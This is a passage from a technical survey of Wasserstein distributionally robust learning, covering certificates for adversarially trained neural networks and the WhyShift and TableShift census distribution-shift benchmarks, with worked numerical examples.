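Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most $K$, and subtracting the transport penalty adds downward curvature of $2\lambda$. If $2\lambda>K$, the loss minus the penalty is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. For such $\lambda$, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point of the robust objective at the same rate as ordinary training approaches one of the ordinary objective, apart from a fixed error if the inner search stops early.

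The same condition limits how far the adversary can move each case. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is $2\lambda$ times the distance moved, so each case moves a distance equal to the slope of the loss there divided by $2\lambda$. If that slope is never more than 10 and the gradient can change by 1,000 per unit of distance, $\lambda$ must exceed 500 and no case moves more than 0.01.

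For real networks, $K$ can be very large. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues note in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) that even the Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard to compute, and that loose upper bounds on it reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier. $K$ concerns second derivatives and is usually no easier to bound. If the penalty on moving points is high enough to guarantee concavity, the moved points stay near the training data and the robust objective is close to the ordinary training loss.

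Many networks have no finite $K$. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is $\max(0,u)$, whose slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues show, with an argument they credit largely to Katz and co-authors, that finding the worst perturbation of an input to a ReLU network is NP-hard when each feature may vary within an interval. A method that always solved this problem efficiently could also efficiently solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The proof shows that the problem is hard for some ReLU networks, but not how hard it is for a typical trained one. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations instead, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). But when the penalty for moving a training case is below the threshold, even a smooth network can have several peaks around that case, and they accept that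 their method then becomes a heuristic like the others.

### The certificate and its terms

For losses no larger than $M$ in size, the certificate holds with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the sample, for all coefficients, radii and prices at once:

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta(z)]\ \le\ \lambda r^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\beta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

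Here $P$ is the source distribution. The first term is the price of the whole transport budget, and the second is the average loss after the adversary's moves, minus what those moves cost. The last term covers sampling error:

$$\epsilon_n(t)=\lambda\,b_1\sqrt{\frac Mn}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(Mu)}\,du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants and $N(Mu)$ is the number of loss functions needed to approximate every loss in the class to within $Mu$. Because the ball has the source at its center and not the sample, the whole radius $r$ is available for a shift in deployment. At $r=0$ the formula bounds the loss on same-source data.

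A one-dimensional example shows how the first two terms behave. Suppose the only training case is at $z=0$ and the loss is $0.1+0.1z+z^2$, capped at 1.2. Moving the case right by $r$ raises its loss by $0.1r+r^2$. Under a type 2 budget, splitting its probability among several points cannot raise the expected loss further, so the worst-case loss is $0.1+0.1r+r^2$ until it reaches the cap at $r=1$. The curvature $K$ equals 2 below the cap, so any multiplier above 1 on the squared distance makes the inner problem concave.

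With $\lambda = 2$, the adversary moves the case by 0.05, $\phi_\lambda$ is 0.1025, and the certificate without the sampling term is $0.1025+2r^2$. At a radius of 0.05, the same distance the adversary moves the case, the certificate equals the true worst case of 0.1075. At a radius of 0.5, the certificate is 0.60, while the true worst case is 0.40. A modeller can close that gap without retraining by recalculating the certificate with $\lambda = 1.1$, where the adversary moves the case by 0.5.

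The sampling term is the weak part of the bound because it depends on the number of distinguishable loss functions, which can be huge for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues say that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. They also offer a version without the sampling term, in which the ball surrounds a given set of test cases. This version is a valid bound on the network's sensitivity on those cases. It also covers every attack that moves each test case by at most $r$, since such attacks stay inside the type 2 ball.

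### What the 2017 experiments measured

The synthetic test uses points in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution and labeled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. Sinha and colleagues removed the points near the circle, which left 70 percent of the data inside. They trained a network with two small hidden layers, with the penalty on moving points set to 2. Most of the adversary's opportunities come from pushing inner points outward, so robust training placed the boundary farther out than ordinary training did. The boundary was also symmetric around the center, as it should be, with ELU activations but not with ReLU.

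The other classification test used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The average straight-line distance between these images and a blank image is 9.21, and the weight on the transport penalty was 0.04 times that, about 0.37. In both tests, Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss they found on test data. The two are nearly equal at the radius reached in training, and the certificate is higher at other radii. The plots leave out the sampling term, so they do not show the full guarantee for the source distribution.

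The certificate also may not hold on MNIST, where the inner problem was strongly concave for only 98 percent of the training images, by a check that Sinha and colleagues describe as approximate. For the remaining images, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one, and the computed $\phi_\lambda$ is then too low to give an upper bound.

Sinha and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary training and with three kinds of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss. Every network classified at least 99 percent of the unperturbed test images correctly. Under attack, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and their network made the fewest, except under strong attacks. When they halved the penalty on perturbations, concavity failed for more than 10 percent of the images and the methods'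 results became harder to tell apart. When the attacks were large, especially when they limited the change in each pixel separately, their network did worse than the others.

In another experiment, the test environment did differ from the training environment. A learning agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps, and the robust version trained against perturbed states of the system.

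| Environment | Ordinary agent, average steps | Robust agent, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains on shifts that the agent was given no information about. But it was compared only with an agent trained in the usual way, and the digit experiments didn't include a network trained with a gradient penalty.

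### From the worst case to a gradient penalty

That missing comparison matters because, at small radii, robust training is approximately a gradient penalty. Gao and colleagues prove this for a broad class of smooth losses, and the main steps are short. Let $g_i$ be the size of the loss's gradient at training case $i$, taken with respect to the data and measured in the dual norm. If the adversary moves the case a small distance $t_i$ in the steepest direction, its loss rises by about $g_it_i$. With a type 2 budget the adversary's problem is therefore approximately

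$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_it_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^2\le r^2.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the maximum is $r\,g$, where $g$ is the root mean square of the $g_i$. The adversary reaches it by moving each case in proportion to its gradient, $t_i=r\,g_i/g$. The error of this approximation comes from curvature. Moving a case by $t_i$ can add or remove at most $\tfrac12Kt_i^2$ compared with the straight-line estimate, which averages to at most $\tfrac12Kr^2$. If the data can take any value, it follows that

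$$\Big|\ \sup_{Q:\ W_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta]-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\beta(z_i)+r\,g\Big)\Big|\ \le\ \tfrac12Kr^2.$$

Halving the radius halves the penalty but divides the possible error by four. This is why Gao and colleagues call the two objectives asymptotically equivalent as the radius shrinks to zero.

The type of ball determines how the penalty combines the gradients of different cases. A type ∞ ball limits how far any part of the probability can move.

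| Type of ball | What the radius limits | Penalty at small radii |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance | Radius × largest gradient |
| 2 | Root mean squared distance | Radius × root mean squared gradient |
| ∞ | Largest distance | Radius × average gradient |

A type 1 adversary can concentrate all its movement of the data where the loss is steepest, while a type ∞ adversary can move each case by no more than the same fixed distance. For type 1, the argument requires data from a distribution with a continuous density and a growing sample, so that some training case eventually lies near the steepest part of the loss.

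The earlier one-dimensional loss shows how quickly the approximation can fail. Its slope at the training case is 0.1, but its Lipschitz constant, the largest slope anywhere, is 2.1.

| Radius | Gradient estimate | True worst-case loss | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.1011 | 0.121 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 42.10 |

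At a radius of 0.1, the gradient estimate misses half of the increase in loss, and at 1 it misses more than nine tenths. Beyond 11 it is too high, because it keeps rising after the loss has stopped. Since the estimate can fall below the true increase, it is not a certificate. The Lipschitz bound is always valid, but at small radii it is far too high, because the steepest part of the loss is far from the training case.

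In general, the estimate is reliable only if $r$ is small compared with $2g/K$, which is 0.1 here. A gradient penalty lowers $g$, so training with it shrinks the range of radii over which the penalty describes the worst case, unless the curvature also falls. A network can have tiny gradients at every training image and still misclassify inputs a short distance away.

### Adversarial training as a Wasserstein method

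In a type ∞ ball, the adversary may move each training case by up to $r$, independently of the others. The worst-case loss is then the average, over the training cases, of the highest loss within distance $r$ of each. Standard adversarial training minimizes this average. Its fastest version takes a single step along the gradient, using the linear approximation above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

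Bai and colleagues turn the first-order expansion into a training method for type 2 balls. They start from TRADES, an adversarial method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for predictions that change when the input changes slightly. They replace its limit on how far each image can move with a budget shared across images, and the attack moves each image in proportion to its gradient. The attack skips misclassified images, which leaves more of the budget for correctly classified ones.

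They used this to fine-tune five networks that earlier adversarial training had already made robust, each for up to 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The radius was 8/255 of the range of pixel values. Accuracy improved under attacks with a shared budget and stayed about the same under attacks with a limit on each image. The gains were smaller for networks whose earlier training had used 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

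Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues return to the fixed penalty on transport but set it low enough for a strong adversary, where the inner problem has many peaks. They found that climbing from each training case separately can move the cases farther than necessary. In one of their examples, cases at $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ climb to peaks at about $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(-3.96,-2.00)$, and the squared distances add up to about 36.6. If each case went to the other's peak, the resulting distribution would be the same, but the total would be only 28.0, almost a quarter less.

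One of their remedies pools the peaks found for all the cases in a batch and gives each case the one that is best for it. With enough cases, this finds the true worst case with high probability, whatever the penalty for moving a case. The other trains a second network to produce the moves, and that network's structure rules out wasteful assignments. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly when attacks may move an image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. AutoAttack combines several attacks to detect networks that look robust only because their gradients keep PGD from finding successful attacks.

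| Training method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 |
| Limit on each image | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 |
| Fixed price, separate climbs | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 |
| Fixed price, shared peaks | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 |
| Fixed price, second network | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 |

Under the particular attacks tested, the 2017 method with a low transport penalty is slightly less accurate than plain adversarial training, and the improved versions are more accurate than both. An attack finds one bad distribution, so it shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a stronger attack may find a worse one. A certificate proves a limit on how bad the worst case can be. The 57.71 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on the network's worst-case accuracy, with no proved lower limit.

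Certificates for classifiers also need careful reading because they usually bound cross-entropy, and a classifier with lower cross-entropy can have a higher error rate. Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for classification, and with two classes it is the logistic loss. For example, a two-class classifier that is barely right on every case has a loss of about 0.693 on each. Another is barely wrong on 99 percent of cases, also with a loss of about 0.693 on each, and confidently right on the rest, with a loss near zero. The second has a lower average loss, about 0.686, but an error rate of 99 percent.

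Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that such reversals exist at every positive radius. A classifier with a worst-case error rate close to 100 percent can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one with a worst-case error rate of zero. Their proof allows arbitrary scoring functions, but they also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher error rate.

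They suggest estimating the error rate directly. As in the first section's example of 100 training cases, the adversary should use its budget on the cases closest to being misclassified. For a network, the distance from a case to the nearest misclassified input is hard to compute, so Le and colleagues search for nearby misclassified inputs and distribute the budget among them. This search can overestimate a distance but never underestimate it, so the resulting error rate is again a lower bound on the worst case.

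### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives upper bounds that need neither smoothness nor a small radius. For each distance $t$, let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss from moving any training case by at most $t$, and let $C$ be the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below $\Delta$. For any rearrangement of the data, the average rise in loss is at most the average of $C$ over the distances moved. Since $C$ is concave, that average is at most $C$ at the average distance, and a type 1 ball limits the average distance to $r$. The worst-case loss is therefore at most the training loss plus $C(r)$. The same argument with squared distances covers type 2.

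For the one-dimensional loss, the type 1 bound is $0.1+1.1r$ up to a radius of 1, compared with $0.1+2.1r$ from the Lipschitz constant, and both the type 1 and the type 2 bounds are exact. With many training cases the bounds can be too high, because $\Delta$ finds the case whose loss can rise most at each distance and applies that rise to every case. Chu also proves a lower bound that averages over the cases, and the true worst case lies between the lower and upper bounds.

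Computing $\Delta$ for a network means solving the hard inner problem again, so Chu replaces $\Delta$ with an "adversarial score", which bounds the rise in loss from any possible input and can be built layer by layer. The score levels off for activations that themselves level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and for normalization layers and attention layers with bounded inputs. For linear layers, ReLU and cross-entropy, the score equals the Lipschitz bound, so the layer-by-layer method does not improve on that bound for a classifier made only of these.

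For small radii, a score that covers every input loses most of the advantage even when the loss levels off. In the one-dimensional example, the best possible score is $2.1r-r^2$. At a radius of 0.05, it gives a bound of 0.2025, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 0.205 and a true type 2 worst case of 0.1075. At a radius of 0.5, the three values are 0.90, 1.15 and 0.40.

Chu tested the score on a network with two layers of 16 hyperbolic tangent units. The network predicts the travel time to the center of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 road junctions. At radii up to 0.001, the score was always tighter than the Lipschitz bound, and it fluctuated less during training than the gradient estimate. The certified bounds are still large in absolute terms, because changing a recorded travel time by one unit counted as a distance of only 0.0001. At a radius of 0.001, the adversary can therefore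 change every travel time by 10 units, so any valid certificate must allow for at least 10 units of extra absolute error.

### Whether a regularized network would have the same certificate

Like the certificates for linear models, that of Sinha and colleagues applies to a model trained with any penalty or none. Someone who knows the curvature bound does not even need to run the adversary. By the calculation behind the gradient penalty, the worst-case loss over the ball around the sample is at most

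$$\text{training loss}+r\,g+\tfrac12Kr^2.$$

Suppose a regularized network has a training loss of 0.10, a root mean squared gradient of 0.5 and a curvature bound of 10. At a radius of 0.1, its certificate is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. An unpenalized network with a training loss of 0.02, a gradient of 5 and a curvature bound of 200 has a certificate of 1.52 at the same radius. A robustly trained network with the same loss, gradient and curvature bound as the regularized one would also have a certificate of 0.20.

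Regularization does not automatically produce such numbers. Weight decay, the most common penalty for neural networks, shrinks the weights and affects gradients and curvature only indirectly. On MNIST, the average squared distance an adversary moved the test images, for a given penalty on distance, differed by orders of magnitude between training methods. It was smallest for the network trained with a fixed penalty on distance. Since that distance reflects the slope of the loss, the ordinarily trained network would probably have had a much weaker certificate at the same radius.

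A penalty on the input gradient is a fairer comparison, and the theory limits how much robust training can improve on it. If $K$ is a valid curvature bound for every model being compared, the robust and gradient-penalized objectives differ by at most $\tfrac12Kr^2$ for each model. The model with the lowest penalized loss therefore has a worst-case loss at most $Kr^2$ above the lowest possible. With $r=0.05$, this bound is 0.025 when $K=10$ but 2.5 when $K=1{,}000$, which no longer rules out a large advantage for robust training. The argument also assumes that training finds the best model for each objective, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate only for their robustly trained networks, so their experiments do not show how close a gradient-penalized network would have come to matching them.

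## Census income from California to Puerto Rico: when the outcome rule changes

The certificates for neural networks in the previous section let inputs move a little and keep labels fixed. Census records pose a different problem, because two people with the same record can have different incomes if they live in different places. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. It used nine features, including age, education, occupation and weekly hours. The training method was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The classifier was right about 81.7 percent of Californians and 71.4 percent of people in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points. (The version published later in 2023 plots 81.4 and 71.8 percent but still gives the drop as 10.3.)

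### Splitting the drop

Puerto Rico differs from California both in who lives there and in what people with a given record earn. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues used a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

Call the source $P$ and the target $Q$, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on people with record $x$ in each place. If the two differ, the outcome rule has changed for that record. But the comparison makes sense only for records that occur in both places. The method therefore uses a shared population $S$ with density

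$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the records in the source and the target. This density is high where a record is common in both places and low where it is rare in either. The total change in loss then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{outcome rule}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

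Suppose that professionals make up 75 percent of the source and 25 percent of the target, and that the shared population is half professionals. In the source, the model errs on 10 percent of professionals and 20 percent of other people. In the target, those rates are 22 and 28 percent. The model's overall error rate is then 12.5 percent in the source and 26.5 percent in the target. In the shared population, it is 15 percent under the source's rule and 25 percent under the target's. Of the 14-point rise from source to target, 10 points come from the conditional shift and 4 from the covariate shift.

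The densities are unknown for real data, so the method trains a second classifier to predict which place a record comes from. It then gives little weight to records that this classifier confidently assigns to one place. Cai and colleagues checked the split on employment prediction, using known types of shift. When they trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population, the method attributed the drop to unfamiliar inputs, such as older people. When they trained a model without education as a feature in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, the method found a conditional shift. *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025), a lecture on this work, matches each part to a remedy. If familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, reweighting the training data may help. If the target contains new kinds of input, the modeller needs data on them. If the rule has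 changed, the modeller needs new labels or features.

For Puerto Rico, the conditional shift accounts for 89 percent of the drop, or about 9.2 of the 10.3 points. This figure describes one model's loss and does not measure how much the rule has changed. A large change in the rule can produce a small conditional part, because the accuracy a model gains where outcomes move towards its predictions offsets the accuracy it loses where they move away.

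### Why English proficiency helps

Liu and colleagues looked for where the rule had changed by fitting one model to each place on the shared population, then fitting a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. For XGBoost, the differences were largest among college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs usually require communication skills, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, but the dataset had no language feature. They therefore added each person's English proficiency from the American Community Survey, the dataset's source.

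With the feature included, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7 percent. Accuracy in California stayed almost the same, at 81.8 percent, so the gap between them shrank to 2.1 points. The feature improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 learning methods in the study.

An identity from probability theory explains how a missing feature can produce a conditional shift. If $c$ is the missing feature, then

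$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x).$$

Even if the rule given both $x$ and $c$ is the same everywhere, the rule given $x$ alone changes when people with the same $x$ differ in $c$ from place to place. Suppose 70 percent of graduates who are fluent in English have high incomes, compared with 30 percent of those who are not, and 90 percent of graduates are fluent in place A but only 30 percent in place B. Without the language feature, a model trained in A predicts a high income for every graduate, which is right 66 percent of the time in A and 42 percent in B. With the feature, it is right 70 percent of the time in both. Adding the feature turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift, which this model can handle.

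The gain in accuracy does not show that language causes the difference in income. In California, people with weak English tend to earn less, so a model that uses the feature will predict low incomes for most people in Puerto Rico. Those predictions will be mostly right if incomes there are low for any reason, such as a weaker economy. Liu and colleagues say only that the missing feature may be one cause, and they call the case study a heuristic vignette. They saw no significant improvement when they tested the same feature on the shift from California to South Dakota, where XGBoost lost 9.9 points.

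In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that a feature can improve a model's predictions even if it only stands in for the real cause. They prove that when hidden confounders (unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the outcome) shift, a model needs to learn relationships specific to each environment. In their simulation, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment but falls with it in the pooled data. Linear regression learns the wrong direction, and so does Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improves the predictions.

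### Seven shifts, and then many more

Liu and colleagues built the Puerto Rico case into a benchmark called WhyShift. The 2023 edition has five datasets, 22 learning methods and more than 86,000 configurations, each a method with particular settings. It covers seven shifts in detail. The table gives XGBoost's drop in accuracy and the share of that drop due to conditional shift. The last column gives the $R^2$ for predicting a configuration's target accuracy from its source accuracy, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

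| Source and target | Outcome | Drop in points | Conditional share | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | High income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Changed address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
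| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | High income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the age shift themselves because they found hardly any natural shifts that were mainly covariate. They also chose the other targets to cover a range of conditional shifts, so the table does not show how common each kind is. The full set of natural shifts with drops above 8 points is a better guide. More than half of the drop was conditional in 87.2 percent of these shifts, and more than 60 percent of it was in 70.2 percent. These percentages must be based on fewer than 169 source-target pairs. The paper describes all 169 as having drops this large, but that number counts every natural pair in these settings, including the one with a drop of 6.4 points.

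Liu and colleagues tested five robust methods in that edition, all built on neural networks. Two protect against reweightings of the training cases, one limiting the reweighting by chi-square divergence and the other focusing on a worst-off fraction of the population (CVaR). Two more are outlier-resistant versions of these, and the fifth is Group DRO. None uses a Wasserstein ball. The five methods were competitive on the shifts to Hawaii, Bogotá and older Californians, but underperformed on the other four. Their accuracy also varied widely with their settings.

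The low values of $R^2$ help explain why. A modeller without target data has to choose a radius by source accuracy, which is a poor predictor of target accuracy after a strong conditional shift. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings using labeled data from Puerto Rico, the robust methods improved notably. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost also improved substantially, so the benefit was not limited to robust methods.

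In a 2025 revision, Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and about 90,000 configurations. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. Model class and tuning affected accuracy more than the ball's type or radius did.

Namkoong's 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, relates the accuracy of 10,000 robust models in the target states to the model class, the type and radius of the ball, the kind of shift and how settings were chosen. Model class mattered most, with trees far ahead. The effect of the ball was inconsistent, and a choice that helped to predict insurance coverage might not help to predict income. Robust training was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what it is designed to improve. This fits *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner,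 Popović and Schmidt, 2022), which found that tree-based models did well on disadvantaged subgroups across eight datasets and more than 340,000 configurations, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

These findings complicate the 2023 edition's verdict on robust methods. Part of these methods' disadvantage came from using neural networks while their strongest competitors used trees. But the trees lost at least as much accuracy from source to target as other models did. Liu and colleagues suggest that trees did better in the target simply because they fitted the source better.

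As the section on norm penalties showed, a linear support vector machine with its usual penalty is the Wasserstein-robust model for some radius, if labels cannot change and the features can take any real value. A benchmark that lists the penalized machine as an ordinary method and the Wasserstein version as a robust one may therefore be comparing a model with itself.

### TableShift and a test with a Wasserstein method

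Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks from areas such as health care, education and lending. Between source and target, the accuracy of their best-tuned tree model fell by between 1.25 points, for predicting income across regions of the United States, and 34.49 points, for predicting whether students at unfamiliar schools would answer the next question correctly. No method consistently beat the ordinary baselines. The robust methods, again based on chi-square, CVaR and groups, could narrow the gap between source and target, but they lowered accuracy in the source. The small drop for income also shows that Puerto Rico is unusual among census comparisons.

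Unlike Liu and colleagues' WhyShift, TableShift found a clear linear trend, with a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. The two results are compatible. TableShift's correlation covers 15 tasks of very different difficulty, and a task that is easy in the source tends to stay easy in the target. The WhyShift figures compare configurations on a single task and shift, as a modeller does when choosing a model.

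TableShift also links the drop in accuracy to changes in how common each outcome is. Source accuracy and the change in label distribution together explain 99 percent of the variance in target accuracy. This is a problem for any Wasserstein ball that holds the labels fixed, because such a ball excludes every change of this kind.

Most later tests concern other kinds of shift or other remedies. TabReD, for example, focuses on changes over time, as *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes. However, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, included a Wasserstein method among the 22 algorithms they tested on 7,650 shifts between US states. Their own method converts each census record into sentences, which a language model turns into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural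 network then makes the prediction, with or without fine-tuning (further training) on 32 labeled cases from the target state. To compare methods, they counted how often each came first, using only the shifts where the best method led the runner-up by more than 1 percent.

| Outcome | Embeddings alone | Embeddings with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 85% | 86% |
| Changed address | 78% | 86% |
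| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

In the comparison without fine-tuning, the Wasserstein method won at most the remaining 15, 22 and 55 percent, which it shared with methods including tree ensembles and four other robust methods. The counts do not show whether it beat an ordinary model of the same class, the comparison that matters most here. The software library *DRO* (2025) makes such comparisons easier by combining 14 robust formulations with nine types of model.

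The fine-tuning results are more informative about what works against conditional shift. On the insurance task, fine-tuning on 32 target labels raised performance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 shifts, but by 5.4 points over the worst 500. The models without fine-tuning also benefited from target data, because Zeng and colleagues used 32 labeled target cases to choose the models' settings.

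### What a ball around California contains

A small example shows why a ball around the source data gives so little protection against conditional shift. Suppose graduate professionals make up 20 percent of the population in both California and Puerto Rico. In California 70 percent of them have high incomes, but in Puerto Rico only 30 percent do. Among everyone else, 15 percent have high incomes in both places. A classifier that predicts high incomes for the professionals and low incomes for everyone else misclassifies 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15 = 18 percent of people in California and 26 percent in Puerto Rico.

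In California 26 percent of people have high incomes, compared with 18 percent in Puerto Rico. If labels cannot change, this difference puts Puerto Rico outside the ball at every radius, like the hospital with a different recovery rate in the first section. A conditional shift that left the overall proportion unchanged could lie inside the ball, but only if the radius were large enough for the adversary to swap features between the groups whose incomes rose and fell.

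Now suppose that changing a label counts as a distance of 1, the type 1 ball has radius 0.1, and features stay fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. The adversary can change any 10 percent of the labels. The real shift changes the outcomes of 40 percent of the professionals, or 8 percent of the population, so Puerto Rico is 0.08 from California and inside the ball. The classifier's worst-case error rate is 18 + 10 = 28 percent, above its actual rate of 26 percent in Puerto Rico.

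But robust training does not improve the classifier. For any model, the adversary can turn any correct prediction into an error by moving that person's record a distance of 1. Every model's worst-case error rate is therefore its California error rate plus 10 points, capped at 100 percent. Robust training thus selects the model with the fewest errors in California, as empirical risk minimization does. A model that predicted low incomes for everyone would have an error rate of 26 percent in California and 18 percent in Puerto Rico. Its certificate is 36 percent, so robust training instead selects the model that does worse in Puerto Rico. A regularized classifier with the same California error rate as that model has the same guarantee.

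The result is stranger with logistic loss because, as the section on logistic regression showed, changing a label then adds the most loss where the model is most confident. Here the model is more confident about everyone else than about the professionals. If it can give each group its own probability, the worst case for the best robust model uses the whole budget to change labels outside the professional group, raising the share of high incomes there from 15 to 27.5 percent. The robust model therefore predicts 27.5 percent for everyone else and still predicts 70 percent for the professionals. The true figures in Puerto Rico are 15 and 30 percent, so robust training has made the correct prediction for everyone else wrong without improving the wrong one for the professionals. At larger radii the prediction for the professionals also falls, but never below 50 percent, so the model never switches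 to predicting low incomes for them.

A uniform penalty for changing labels depends on how many labels change and ignores any pattern among them. In the Puerto Rico data, outcomes changed most for a recognizable group of people, mostly in one direction and perhaps for a common reason. Changing the labels of 8 percent of the population at random incurs exactly the same penalty. The Wasserstein ball contains both kinds of change, and the adversary chooses whatever increases the model's loss most, which may not resemble any real difference between two places.

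Namkoong's talk gives evidence of this mismatch for a robust method based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Training tree models on the method's worst-case distribution for the insurance task improved their accuracy in the worst of 50 target states, as intended, but considerably reduced their accuracy over all the states.

### The defence: better costs and unmet conditions

An advocate can reply that a uniform transport cost for label changes is a poor choice that the theory does not require. Suppose changing a professional's label from high to low income has cost 1 and every other label change has infinite cost. The original classifier's worst-case error rate is still 18 percent plus the radius. For the model that predicts low incomes for everyone, the allowed changes only correct errors, so its worst case stays at 26 percent. Robust training now switches to this model once the radius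 exceeds 0.08, the size of the real shift.

This works, but the modeller has to know which group will change, in which direction and by roughly how much. Liu and colleagues found the affected group using labeled records from Puerto Rico, and anyone who has such records can also train on them. Adding 250 records from the affected group improved all five types of model they tried, and improved them more than adding 250 records chosen at random. Redesigning the transport cost makes more sense when the knowledge comes from elsewhere, as when an economist knows that professional salaries are lower in Puerto Rico but has no individual records to train on. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* points out that target data are often unavailable during model development, and in that case collecting more of them doesn't help.

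Namkoong also favours designing balls to fit observed shifts rather than for mathematical convenience, and tried several designs. One let a Wasserstein adversary move only the features that differed most between younger and older people. Another, for the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, used a reweighting method and allowed changes in the relation between insurance coverage and selected features, including income, where the real change was largest. In the tests with reweighting methods, performance varied a lot with the choice of features, so a redesigned ball can help but may not if the modeller selects the wrong ones.

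The other defence is that low average accuracy in a benchmark does not refute a certificate. For most of these shifts, nobody has shown that the target lies inside the ball. In the example where the ball does not allow labels to change, Puerto Rico is outside it, so a high loss there does not contradict the certificate. This defence is correct, but it applies equally to a regularized model's certificate, and these benchmarks test whether robust training gives better predictions, not whether certificates hold.

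Even a crude certificate can be a useful warning. When changing a label counts as a distance of 1 and the radius is 0.1, the certificate shows that a classifier with 82 percent accuracy in California could fall to 72 percent if outcomes changed for a tenth of the population. But the calculation is just 82 minus 10, whatever the training method, and the estimate of a tenth has to come from knowledge of Puerto Rico.

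## Image classifiers on new cameras, places and styles: pixel distance and real change

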